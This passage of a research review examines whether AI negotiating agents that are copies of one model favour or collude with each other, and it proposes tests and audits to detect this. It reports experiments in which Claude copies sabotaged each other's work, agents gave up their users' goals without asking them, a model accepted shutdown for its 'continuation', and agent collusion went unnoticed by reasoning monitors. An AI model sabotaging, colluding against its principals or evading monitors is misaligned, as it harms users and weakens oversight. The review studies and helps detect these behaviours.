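An experiment that edited the judges' own responses gives better evidence. Another model replaced two words in each response with synonyms, which left its quality almost unchanged. The judges then recognized their own responses less often and showed less harmful self-preference. The same edits had much less effect when the judges compared two other models' responses, so a loss of quality probably doesn't explain the drop in self-preference.

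Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the differences in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's response, so that both responses were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. With no difference in style to go on, the judge apparently favoured the response it agreed with and said it had written it.

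Style still influenced the judge's choice when the judge could see it. When Mahbub and Feng swapped the reasoning attached to the judge's and competitor's answers, the three stronger models tended to switch to the competitor's answer, which now came with their own reasoning.

Much of what looks like self-preference may simply be error. A judge that got a hard question wrong is likely to misjudge other responses to it as well. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong response with a wrong response from another model:

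excess self-preference = chance of picking its own wrong response − chance of picking the other model's wrong response

They applied this test to four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and of Mahbub and Feng, and half of the results lost statistical significance. In Mahbub and Feng's setting, Llama 4 Scout picked its own wrong responses 35.3% of the time, but the excess was only 6.5 percentage points, and it was negative for the two smallest judges.

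Some self-preference did remain, and it may grow with ability. On general requests, the excess was about zero or slightly negative for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but it was 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. These models are old, and stronger ones could have a larger excess.

### Why hiding style may fail in a negotiation

A marketplace could try to stop copies from recognising each other by having a neutral program rewrite every message. The program would delete any mention of Claude and standardise the punctuation, but it would have to leave the offers and arguments intact. If the buyer's agent thinks $800 is a fair price for a laptop, and the seller's agent proposes $800 for the same reasons, the rewriting has hidden very little. Mahbub and Feng's result suggests that the agents could then give such agreement more weight as a sign that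 they are copies, because it is the main clue left.

Also removing the arguments might work better, since the similarity ratings in Kundu and colleagues' experiment fell when the models saw only answers. This would probably make the agents' results only slightly worse, since copies in Liang and Xu's supply contracts did almost as well when they could exchange only numbers.

The paraphrasing result may not apply to bargaining. The judges chose between two responses, both in their own style, whereas a negotiating agent deals with one counterpart whose messages would be in a neutral style. The judges also had no opposing instructions. A seller's agent told to get a high price will argue for $950, and a copy told to buy cheaply has less reason to find that argument convincing.

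### From preference to concession

The experiments on self-preference are weak evidence about whether an agent would concede more to its copy, because a judge loses nothing by favouring its own text, while an agent that concedes too much costs its principal money. None of them measured both whether a model recognised its copy and what price it agreed to in the same negotiation.

Bargaining results so far show little sign that models make concessions to their copies. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 was as willing to raise its demands against a copy as against other models. The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.1 failed to recognise its copy or recognised it and bargained just as hard.

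An agent might also recognise its counterpart as a copy but fail to act on that knowledge. Cosentino and colleagues conclude from their car negotiations that modelling a partner and carrying out a strategy over several turns are separate abilities.

An agent that recognises its copy won't necessarily be more generous to it. A seller's agent that recognises its copy, and knows the copy tends to split the difference, could exploit this by opening at $1,050 instead of $950. If the buyer's agent opens at $750 and they meet in the middle, the price rises from $850 to $900, and the seller's principal gains $50.

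## When copies cooperate and when they fight

An agent that knows its counterpart is a copy may have a reason to cooperate even if the two will never meet again. Both will probably reason alike, so each can expect the other to make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, and language models also give different answers.

### Should an agent expect its copy to choose alike?

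The usual example is a prisoner's dilemma that two players play once, without talking. The table gives one player's points, using the payoffs from the experiments by Kundu and colleagues.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| This player defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting always earns one point more, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

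Suppose the players are copies of one model with the same instructions. If they always reach the same conclusion, they either both cooperate and get 2 points each or both defect and get 1 point each, so cooperating is better. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. A superrational player in a symmetric game assumes that equally rational players will make the same choice, and picks the option that is best if everyone picks it.

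The argument fails under causal decision theory (CDT), where an action's value depends on what it causes, because the agent's choice has no effect on a copy that is choosing separately. Defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an action's value depends on the results the agent can expect given that it takes the action, and choosing to cooperate is evidence that the copy is cooperating too.

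Let c be the chance that the copy cooperates if the agent cooperates, and d the chance that it cooperates if the agent defects. The expected points are

- cooperating: 2c
- defecting: 1 + 2d

EDT therefore recommends cooperation when c − d is more than ½. CDT uses the same probability on both lines because the agent's choice doesn't change it, so defecting always scores one point more.

Defenders of EDT can point out that two copies that follow it get 2 points each, while two that follow CDT get 1 each. Defenders of CDT can answer that either cooperating copy would have got 3 by defecting. Functional decision theory, a newer rival to both, treats a decision as the output of a procedure that every copy runs, so the agent in effect chooses for all of them.

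Language models choose partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its model cooperates 90% of the time or 10% of the time. If it cooperates, the 90% figure becomes more likely, and c is 82%. If it defects, the 10% figure becomes more likely, and d is 18%. The difference is 0.64, so EDT recommends cooperation. But an agent that knew from a long record that its model cooperates exactly 70% of the time would learn nothing about the copy from its own choice. Both c and d would be 70%, and EDT would recommend defection too.

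The evidential argument therefore works only for an agent that is unsure how its model behaves. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents have this uncertainty because they predict their own future actions along with everything else. The paper's agents planned ahead and consistently settled into cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Meulemans and colleagues explain this cooperation with a theory in which an agent infers whether its partner behaves as it does, then treats its own deliberation as evidence of what the partner will decide.

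### Training copies against each other

Training can also teach a model to defect against its copies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment with the model Kimi K2.6. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more likely to repeat answers that score well. The training used 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma between copies. In one, two stalls at a fair sell the same goods, and each either keeps the standard price or slashes it.

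The training compared 16 answers to each prompt, graded each by the points it would earn on average against the others, and reinforced those that did better than the group. In a group with both cooperators and defectors, defectors always score higher, so the training favours defection even though a group of cooperators would earn more in total.

After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory (CDT) as the correct theory. It said that cooperating with a copy is irrational 18 times out of 20, up from none before training. The experiment also used part of DTBench, which Epoch AI describes as a set of 537 questions about decisions that reveal how similar agents behave. On the 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory (EDT) to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

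A provider that trained its agents by having them bargain against their own copies might therefore unintentionally make them less cooperative. Customers of the two stalls would benefit, because cooperation between the stalls is collusion between sellers. Ordinary training would probably have a weaker effect than this experiment, which was designed to produce the effect with few resources.

### How similar is similar enough?

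Exact copies are rare, so Kundu and colleagues extended the argument to agents that are only partly alike. Let b be the chance that when one agent changes its strategy, the other makes the same change. They call a shared strategy a similarity equilibrium if neither agent can expect to do better by changing it, given that the other will make the same change with probability b. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0. When b is 1, the agents are exact copies, and the shared strategy that gives everyone the most is a similarity equilibrium.

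Suppose that both players are cooperating and one considers defecting. It would get 3 if the other kept cooperating and 1 if the other followed, so it can expect

3 × (1 − b) + 1 × b = 3 − 2b

Cooperation is stable if 2 is at least 3 − 2b, which means that b must be at least 0.5. If b is below 0.5, the only stable outcome is mutual defection. For a complete switch from cooperation to defection, the general condition is

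b ≥ (payoff from defecting alone − payoff from mutual cooperation) ÷ (payoff from defecting alone − payoff from mutual defection)

The fraction on the right-hand side also sets how patient sellers must be to keep prices high, except that in their case it is compared with the discount factor δ instead of b. Similarity can therefore sustain cooperation in a single meeting, as the prospect of future meetings does for regular traders.

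The full definition is stricter because it also allows an agent to defect only some of the time. This makes no difference with the payoffs above. With another common set, 5, 3, 1 and 0, switching entirely to defection no longer benefits the agent once b reaches 1/2, but occasional defection still benefits it until b reaches 2/3.

Two agents can agree often even when b is 0. Two unrelated models that each cooperate 95% of the time will make the same choice in about 90% of games, but neither model's choice is evidence about the other's. If a marketplace told agents that they agreed on 90% of test questions, they could mistake that figure for b and cooperate much more than the evidence justified.

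### What nine models did with a similarity score

Models differ greatly in how much they cooperate, even when they have been told nothing about the other player. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the provider was the best predictor. Over several generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's. If two copies of Opus 4.6 cooperate, they may therefore be doing what each would do with any other player.

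*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Because baseline cooperation is so low, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a good place to test whether similarity between agents affects it.

Kundu and colleagues told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to their own, varying X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They also instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent had the same information.

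| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from none to full, becoming full somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o, an older model | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

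Each figure comes from only ten samples, so a rate near the middle of the scale could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The contrast between GPT 5.4 mini and the six models in the first row is too large to be chance. The shape of Haiku's curve is less certain and depended on the prompt's wording. Haiku's cooperation rose steadily with similarity when the prompt named a test as the source of the score, but Haiku always defected when the prompt described the same score as a difference between the agents.

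In its written reasoning, Haiku drew opposite conclusions from its similarity to the other player. At 80% similarity, it sometimes calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 points on average and defecting 1.4, so it cooperated. At 100%, it reasoned that defecting was the better choice for both players, that its copy would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. An agent that treats its own choice as already settled can accept that its copy will match it and still see no reason to cooperate. GPT 5.4 mini reasoned in much the same way.

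The models that cooperated mostly gave selfish reasons. Another model checked their reasoning for 17 kinds of justification and found that their own score was an important consideration in every setting. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses, while concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. So an agent that cooperates with its copy may be trying to win as many points as it can, as its instructions require, rather than being disloyal.

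The formula for b predicted some of the models' behaviour well. Under the original payoffs, where the theoretical threshold for cooperating is 0.5, Gemini with a high reasoning setting switched sharply at a stated similarity of about 50%. Kundu and colleagues also raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 and the payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 6, which lowers the threshold to 0.2. In another version, they raised these payoffs to 10 and 11, which lowers it to 0.1. With the higher payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached almost full cooperation at stated similarities between 10% and 30%.

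### Scores that mean nothing

Many models relied on the score without checking whether it was meaningful. In one condition, the prompt described the score as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to the agents. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that such a score was noise. Even so, when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the only information in the prompt about the score was that it existed but was unavailable.

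In a market, a false claim of similarity could therefore win concessions with no evidence behind it.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for pairs of five models and had the models play using those scores. Mutual defection would give an average of 1 point and mutual cooperation 2. The models averaged 1.02 points when the score was how often they gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam, and 1.62 when it was their own rating of how alike they were on that exam. Models from different providers therefore cooperated partly because they overestimated their similarity, and using agents from different providers would not prevent such cooperation.

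### Telling a model that it is playing itself

A principal or marketplace is more likely to give an agent the other side's model name than a percentage. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested the effect of a name in a 20-round game. In each round, two players received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the players shared it equally. A player who puts in one point gets back only 0.8, but the other player also gets 0.8. If both put in everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10.

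The opponent was identified as "another AI agent" in some prompts and by the player's own model name in others. The model name was false in the two-player games, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3. The table shows how using the model name changed the average contribution per round when both players had the same kind of instruction.

| Instruction to both players | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3 |
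|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put collective welfare first | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Rules of the game only | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Put own payoff first | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

Superrationality would explain the last row. By the similarity formula, contributing is worthwhile in this game once b exceeds 0.25, so a selfish player facing its copy should contribute everything. But superrationality doesn't explain why models that were supposed to care about the common good contributed less. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of defection.

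Another reading is that the name made the models follow their instructions less closely. With both kinds of instruction, it moved contributions in the opposite direction from the one requested. The gap between public-spirited and selfish players shrank by about 5 points for GPT-4o and Qwen3, and by 3 to 4 for the other two. If this were a general pattern, an agent would follow its principal less closely whenever it believed it faced its copy, which would be a serious problem in a negotiation.

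The pattern did not hold when Long and Teplica repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, stopped asking for reasoning, and no longer reminded the players every round whom they were facing. When both players had the same kind of instruction, no model's average changed by more than about 0.6 points, and for Llama and Qwen3 the gap between public-spirited and selfish players grew slightly instead. Long and Teplica also ran a version with four real copies, in which a public-spirited Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew that it was playing itself. In the first experiment, it had contributed less. All these models are old, but the results show the risk of drawing conclusions from a single prompt.

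A model told that the other player shares its name might behave differently because it feels some tie to its copies, or only because it expects the other player to choose as it does. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) separated these explanations using more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices did. Apparently they were responding to the expected match in behaviour and gave copies no extra favour.

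If that holds in negotiations, knowing that its counterpart is a copy matters to an agent only as far as it helps the agent predict what the counterpart will do. Opposing instructions should make that prediction less reliable.

### Shared weights or shared goals

A model might also care about its copies for their own sake. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, explain how to tell this apart from cooperation over a common goal. An agent that cares about its copies should keep helping them when their interests conflict with its own, while one that helps them because they want the same thing should stop. The second kind of agent would do little harm to a principal in a sale, because the buyer and seller want different prices.

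The experiment put models in an imaginary environment where each agent earns credits, pays 10 credits a round for upkeep, and is shut down if its balance falls below zero. A model chose between packages that gave different amounts of credit to itself and another agent. The prompts varied whether the other agent had the same weights, the same context, both or neither. Other prompts called it a "continuation" or a "fork" of the model, or described it as a different model with similar goals.

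GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for another agent as highly as one for itself when that agent was its continuation, its fork, or a different model with similar goals. It valued the other agent's credits less in the remaining conditions, including the one closest to what a negotiating agent faces, in which the other agent had the same weights but a different context. This suggests that similar goals mattered more to Sol than shared weights.

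Sol's choices also depended on whether the other agent was called a "continuation" or a "fork", although both words referred to a duplicate of the model's entire context. Sol often accepted shutdown so that its continuation could receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for its fork. The other agent could do the same things for Sol under either name, so Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that Sol places some value on an agent it regards as itself.

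Claude Fable 5.1 valued other agents' credits as highly as its own, whatever their weights or context. It was noticeably harsher only towards an agent that spent its spare credits on video games. A seller's agent with such preferences would be indifferent to the price of a laptop, because each dollar its principal lost would go to the buyer. But the agents in this experiment had no principals, and Perrault and Wilder stress that reframing the task can dramatically change what current models do.

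Another experiment tested whether models would favour copies because copies are predictable. The prompt described an evaluation that would run many times and measure the average credits a model earned, which should make cooperation between copies attractive. Fable began to favour its copies over other agents, but Sol and GLM 5.3, the third model in the study, became more selfish.

Sol's response is surprising because a model that endorses functional decision theory might be expected to cooperate with its copies. In the experiment on Kimi, Sol and Claude Fable 5 each named this theory as their preferred one 100 times out of 100. Sol's choices suggest that a model's philosophical opinions are a poor guide to how it will bargain.

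### Copies that sabotaged one another

Anthropic has tested copies whose tasks could not all succeed. Three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. They started out unaware of one another. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The copies then sabotaged each other's work and protected their own.

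The conflict ended differently depending on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and recorded a truce when all three agents agreed on a way to stop.

| Model | How the conflicts ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A truce in 98% of episodes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force, or not at all |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview also mostly settled within two hours. In the successful episodes, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. Many apologised, undid the damage and asked for a human to step in. More capable agents were not always more peaceful, since Mythos agents often used force before agreeing to a truce.

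The copies followed their own users' instructions to the point of wrecking one another's work, which is strong evidence that copies don't automatically take each other's side. It is weaker evidence about copies that know they are facing other copies, because these agents did not know at first that the others existed.

Some truces raise a different concern. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version of the software would win. The agent working in the language Rust planned to propose measures that would look neutral but favour Rust, so it was still serving its user. When it won, the other two agents abandoned their users' requests and let it take over.

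This comes close to collusion against principals, as defined so far, because the agents decided among themselves that two users would not get what they wanted. However, at least two of the three users had to be disappointed, and more fighting could have left all three without working software. The more serious fault is that the losing agents conceded without asking their users. A loyal contractor who found two others rebuilding the same system would have called the client before agreeing to a contest.

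### A buyer's agent and a seller's agent are not exact copies

Kundu and colleagues point out that two agents are exact copies only if they share the model, the surrounding software and the instructions. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have opposing instructions, so their b must be below 1, possibly far below. The theory of similarity equilibrium also applies only to symmetric games, where the players could swap places without changing anything. In a sale, the seller's agent asks for more and the buyer's agent offers less, so they can't make the same move. They can still follow the same policy, such as holding firm or being candid about what their principals want.

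When only the price is at issue, the two principals gain little if both agents concede equally, because the price stays about where it was. Similarity between the agents could still help avoid a breakdown. The game of chicken is a fair model of two agents who each wait for the other to give way before a deadline. In the version that Kundu and colleagues used, a player who holds firm alone gains 1 and the other loses 1, while both lose 10 if neither gives way. Without a similarity score, most models gave way 90% of the time, and with almost any score, most always did. Gemma was an exception at 0% similarity, where it never gave way. The reasoning was that a completely different player would do the opposite and step aside.

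Candour matters more when the contract has other terms, such as fast delivery in the laptop sale. The gains are the same as for the two firms that traded every month: $250 each if both agents are candid, $200 each if neither is, and, if only one conceals, $350 for its side and $150 for the other. A complete switch to concealment therefore stops being profitable at the same threshold of about 0.67, with b in place of δ.

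An agent could also conceal only occasionally, which would still benefit it under these payoffs unless the two agents were exact copies. Under the full definition, agents with a b of 0.9 would be candid about 89% of the time, those with a b of 0.5 a third of the time, and those with a b below one-third never. Moderately similar agents would therefore miss the delivery quite often. These figures also depend on the two sides being interchangeable, which real buyers and sellers are not.

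Even if copies managed to be candid, one principal could lose by it. Suppose the seller can wait and the buyer needs a laptop today. Hard bargaining might produce a price of $950 without the delivery, which gives the seller $350 and the buyer $50. Two candid agents that include the delivery and split the surplus evenly would agree on $900. Each side would then gain $250, which is $100 less for the seller than under hard bargaining and $200 more for the buyer.

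Someone equally likely to be on either side would prefer candour, which gives $250 every time, to hard bargaining, which averages $200. An agent that asks which policy would be best for all its copies to follow could reach the same conclusion. But this seller is already in the stronger position and has hired an agent for this sale. If the seller never agreed to the policy, the agent has given away $100 of the seller's money to benefit other people. A firm that buys and sells laptops every week might accept the policy because it would gain over time.

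The seller's agent can disclose some facts and withhold others. It could reveal that delivery costs the seller $50, learn that delivery is worth $150 to the buyer, and keep quiet about the $600 minimum. The two sides could then agree on $1,050 with delivery, which gives the seller $400 and the buyer $100. Both would be $50 better off than with the $950 deal, and the seller would keep the advantage of being able to wait.

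## How to test whether two agents are colluding

A single deal is very weak evidence of collusion. Suppose that loyal agents would leave the laptop's buyer with 40% of the surplus on average, that two copies of one model leave the buyer with 50%, and that single deals vary around both averages with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, the copies are only about 1.13 times as likely as loyal agents to produce an even split. Someone who put the probability of collusion at 50% before seeing an even split should raise it to only 53% afterward.

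A transcript can prove that an agent failed its principal, but it seldom shows why. Suppose a seller had a firm offer of $900 and its agent accepted $800. The transcript could look much the same whether the agent made an arithmetic error, was too eager to agree, or conceded because the other agent was a copy of itself. To separate these causes, a tester has to run many negotiations and change one thing at a time.

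### Four pairings of two models

A tester can begin by running two models, A and B, in every combination of seller and buyer. Let AB stand for the average result when A sells and B buys. If the result is simply the seller's skill plus the buyer's skill, then

AA + BB = AB + BA

because each side of the equation contains each model once as a seller and once as a buyer. A gap between the two sides means that something happens between copies that their separate skills don't explain.

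Here is an invented example, in which each score is the percentage of the possible surplus that a pair captures.

| | A buys | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| A sells | 90 | 84 |
| B sells | 82 | 86 |

The same-model pairs total 176 and the mixed pairs total 166, an excess of 10, or 5 points per same-model pair. Comparing only the two cells in the top row would have been misleading, because A might be a better buyer than B.

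Skills don't always add, so other rules are worth checking. If the two skills multiplied, the mixed pairs should score about 88, and the excess would be almost zero. If the weaker agent alone determined the result, the mixed pairs should score 86, and the excess would be 4 points. Neither rule accounts for the full 10-point excess.

The excess is positive in this example because the copies waste less than the mixed pairs, which is good for the principals as a group. Collusion that hurt both principals would make the excess negative. To detect collusion that hurt only one, the tester would repeat the calculation with the buyer's share of the surplus.

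Liang and Xu's supply contracts contain all the numbers this test needs. The table gives the excess per same-model pair, in percentage points.

| Models | Surplus captured | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro | +0.3 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | +3.4 | +1.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max | +2.8 | +2.6 |

The three comparisons show no sign that copies destroyed surplus, and the buyer's share rose in some and fell in others. If copies favoured each other in that experiment, the effect was small or inconsistent.

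Comparing the four pairings can't show what causes an excess. Copies might understand each other's messages better, settle on the same round number or recognise each other. The comparison also can't detect a habit that A and B share, because the habit affects all four pairings alike.

### How many negotiations a test needs

The number of negotiations depends on how much single deals vary and how small a difference the tester wants to detect. For a comparison of two groups, the standard formula is

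negotiations per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

To detect a 10-point difference in the buyer's share when the standard deviation is 20 points, a tester needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/10)², or about 63 negotiations per group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 251 negotiations per group.

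The four-pairing test needs about as many negotiations in total as a comparison of two groups. With the same standard deviation, detecting an excess of 5 points per same-model pair takes about 126 negotiations in each pairing, or 504 in all.

These figures assume independent negotiations. If the tester runs each scenario ten times, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of negotiations grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 63 to about 176. Using the same scenarios in both groups offsets part of this increase, but twenty negotiations over different goods generally provide more information than two hundred over the same laptop.

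### Changing the principal's instructions

Two copies of a model could reach unusual terms and still respond fully to their principals' instructions. To check whether they do, the tester gives the seller's agent two different instructions, keeps the buyer's instructions fixed, and measures how far the average price moves. The tester then repeats the test with a different model as the buyer's agent for comparison.

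In the earlier example, a higher opening offer raised the price by $40 against a rival provider's model but by only $10 against a copy. That $30 gap is a difference between two differences, so it takes more data to establish than a single difference of the same size. If individual prices have a standard deviation of $80, each of the four groups needs about 223 negotiations.

The test needs an instruction that normally changes the deal. Giving the agent a number usually works better than asking it to sound tough, which had little effect on prices in *Project Deal*. A firm outside offer is better still because it creates a clear right answer. If the seller already has an offer of $900, the tester can count how often the agent accepts less than that from a copy of itself and from a rival model. Distinguishing a 2% failure rate from an 8% rate takes about 200 negotiations per group.

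A small response to instructions isn't evidence of collusion unless the response is larger against other models. Even then, the rival may be better at resisting a high opening offer. Testing against several rival models would make this explanation less likely, but the tester can rule it out by keeping the same two models and changing only the information an agent has about its counterpart.

### Changing what an agent knows about its counterpart

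In an identity test, two copies of one model negotiate, and the tester varies how the seller's agent's prompt describes the buyer's agent. One version correctly identifies the buyer's agent as a copy, another leaves its identity out, and a third falsely names a different model. The tester also pairs different models, and in some of these runs the prompt falsely identifies the counterpart as a copy.

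| Pattern in the results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Copies reach different terms from mixed pairs, whatever the label | Shared habits |
| The terms change whenever the label says "copy", even falsely | The agent's belief that it faces a copy |
| Unlabelled copies reach different terms from unlabelled mixed pairs, but a false label removes the difference | The agent recognises its copy from the messages |

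An agent might not believe a false label about its counterpart, in which case behavior that depends on recognizing a copy would look like habit. Restricting the agents to numerical offers would remove most stylistic clues, though similar offers could still reveal that the counterpart is a copy.

A good control prompt mentions the counterpart's model and says that it is unknown. If a tester compares a "copy" label only with no label, the result could come from raising the subject of identity. In the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, some models cooperated when the prompt merely mentioned a similarity score without giving its value. The test also needs several wordings, because the effects of a model's name in Long and Teplica's experiment largely disappeared when they changed the prompts.

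It also helps to tell only one agent at a time that it faces a copy. If both agents believe this and each concedes $50, the concessions cancel out in the price and the test misses them. If only the seller's agent is told, its concession lowers the price.

### Benchmarks and forced price cuts

A regulator usually can't rerun a market with different models, so it has to work with the prices sellers charged. It can compare these with a competitive benchmark, as the collusion index does for sellers and Liang and Xu's equilibrium does for a supply contract. Either comparison requires good estimates of costs and demand. In the four-seller market, where a unit costs 1.00 to make and the Nash price is 1.33, a price of 1.82 is about two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. If a unit actually cost 1.50, 1.82 would be the competitive price.

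Forcing a price cut and watching how rivals respond requires less information about costs, and it directly tests for the punishment that sustains collusion. Calvano and colleagues could force a cut because they controlled the pricing programs. In a real market, a cooperating seller could make the cut but would risk starting a price war.

A rival's response to a price cut has to be compared with a benchmark, because sellers that aren't colluding also react to price cuts. Suppose all four sellers charge 2.05 and one cuts to 1.60. If the other two hold their prices, a rival that cares only about today's profit does best by charging about 1.50, so a fall to 1.50 is no sign of punishment. A fall to 1.35 would earn the rival less today than charging 1.50. If prices then returned to 2.05, that deeper cut would be hard to explain except as a deterrent.

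This test works only when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, as two firms that trade every month do. Suppose their agents normally tell each other what delivery costs the seller and what it is worth to the buyer. The tester can make one agent withhold its figure once. If the other agent then withholds its own figure and later starts sharing it again, the cooperation probably depends on the threat of losing it.

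### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed an audit that uses only one seller's records. A seller counts as non-collusive if its prices are close to the best response to the market it faces, including whatever its rivals charge. A colluding seller forgoes the extra profit from undercutting, and this forgone profit appears in the data as regret:

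regret = average of (profit from the best replacement price − profit earned)

The audit looks for one replacement for each price the seller used. For example, it calculates what the seller would have earned by charging 0.60 every time it actually charged 0.66.

One of the paper's examples shows why it matters that the audit considers a separate replacement for each price a seller charged. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and buyers value each product at anything from 0 to 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller can tell which buyers have low valuations, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it would pass a simpler audit that compares its profit with what the best fixed price would have earned. But it fails the stricter audit, because it would have earned more by replacing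 0.66 with 0.60 and keeping the 0.30 price.

For every round, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold, and the probability with which the software chose each possible price. Sales at untried prices are unknown, so the software must sometimes try other prices. If it tries a price 2% of the time, the audit multiplies the sales observed at that price by 50 to estimate total sales had it charged that price in every round. The method assumes that the seller's cost is constant and within a known range, and that a higher price never increases sales. It needs no data about rivals.

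Many sellers would never try every price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) therefore assumes the worst case for the seller at each untried price, which is that sales would be the same as at the next lower price the seller did try. A seller passes the audit if its regret is low even on this assumption.

The formal guarantee requires an enormous amount of data:

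rounds = 2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × highest price ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, α the accepted chance of error, r the permitted regret, and π the smallest probability of any price the software uses. With ten prices up to 1, a 5% chance of error, a permitted regret of 0.05 and a minimum probability of 1%, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and a useful estimate may take far fewer rounds. Still, the potential need for so many rounds is why Hartline and colleagues recommend the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

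Testing for collusion is hard partly because collusion can leave little regret. In a simulation with the same two costs, Q-learning sellers mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. Under the simulation's demand, the first seller would have earned only about 4% more by dropping its price to 0.50.

The simulation also showed that a colluding seller can pass if the auditor is unsure of its cost. After a million rounds, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller passes if the auditor considers a cost of 0.30 plausible, even though it would fail at its true cost. The auditor therefore has to investigate costs separately. Hartline and colleagues suggest that suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter.

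A seller with poor software can fail the audit without colluding. The audit's designers accept this because good software is readily available, so a seller has little legitimate reason to use software that doesn't optimise.

The same idea could help a principal check its own agent, although it was not designed for this. A firm that sells laptops every day could vary its agent's opening offers at random and estimate what other offers would have earned. An agent that gives in too easily would have high regret because its prices are too low. If its regret were high only against copies of itself, the firm would have reason to suspect favouritism.

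### Reading what the agents write

Agents' messages and stated reasoning are the easiest evidence to collect, but they may not reveal collusion that affects prices. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues found a pattern in a pricing model's internal activity. Adjusting the pattern's strength raised or lowered prices and profits. Seven language models then checked the agents' reasoning for collusion, and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.025 with the change (p = 0.867). If these figures come from an ordinary correlation test, they imply about 50 data points, so a true correlation of up to about 0.3 remains possible.

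How much the text reveals seems to depend on the agents and the setting. In a task by Shi and colleagues, two agents approve or reject each other's work but can't send enough of it for a proper check. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) reports 480 rounds of this task, 229 of them counted as collusive. Claude Sonnet 5 found reasoning about collusion in only 2 of those 229. Rose and colleagues aren't sure that the agents in the other collusive rounds colluded deliberately, since poor judgement would produce the same approvals.

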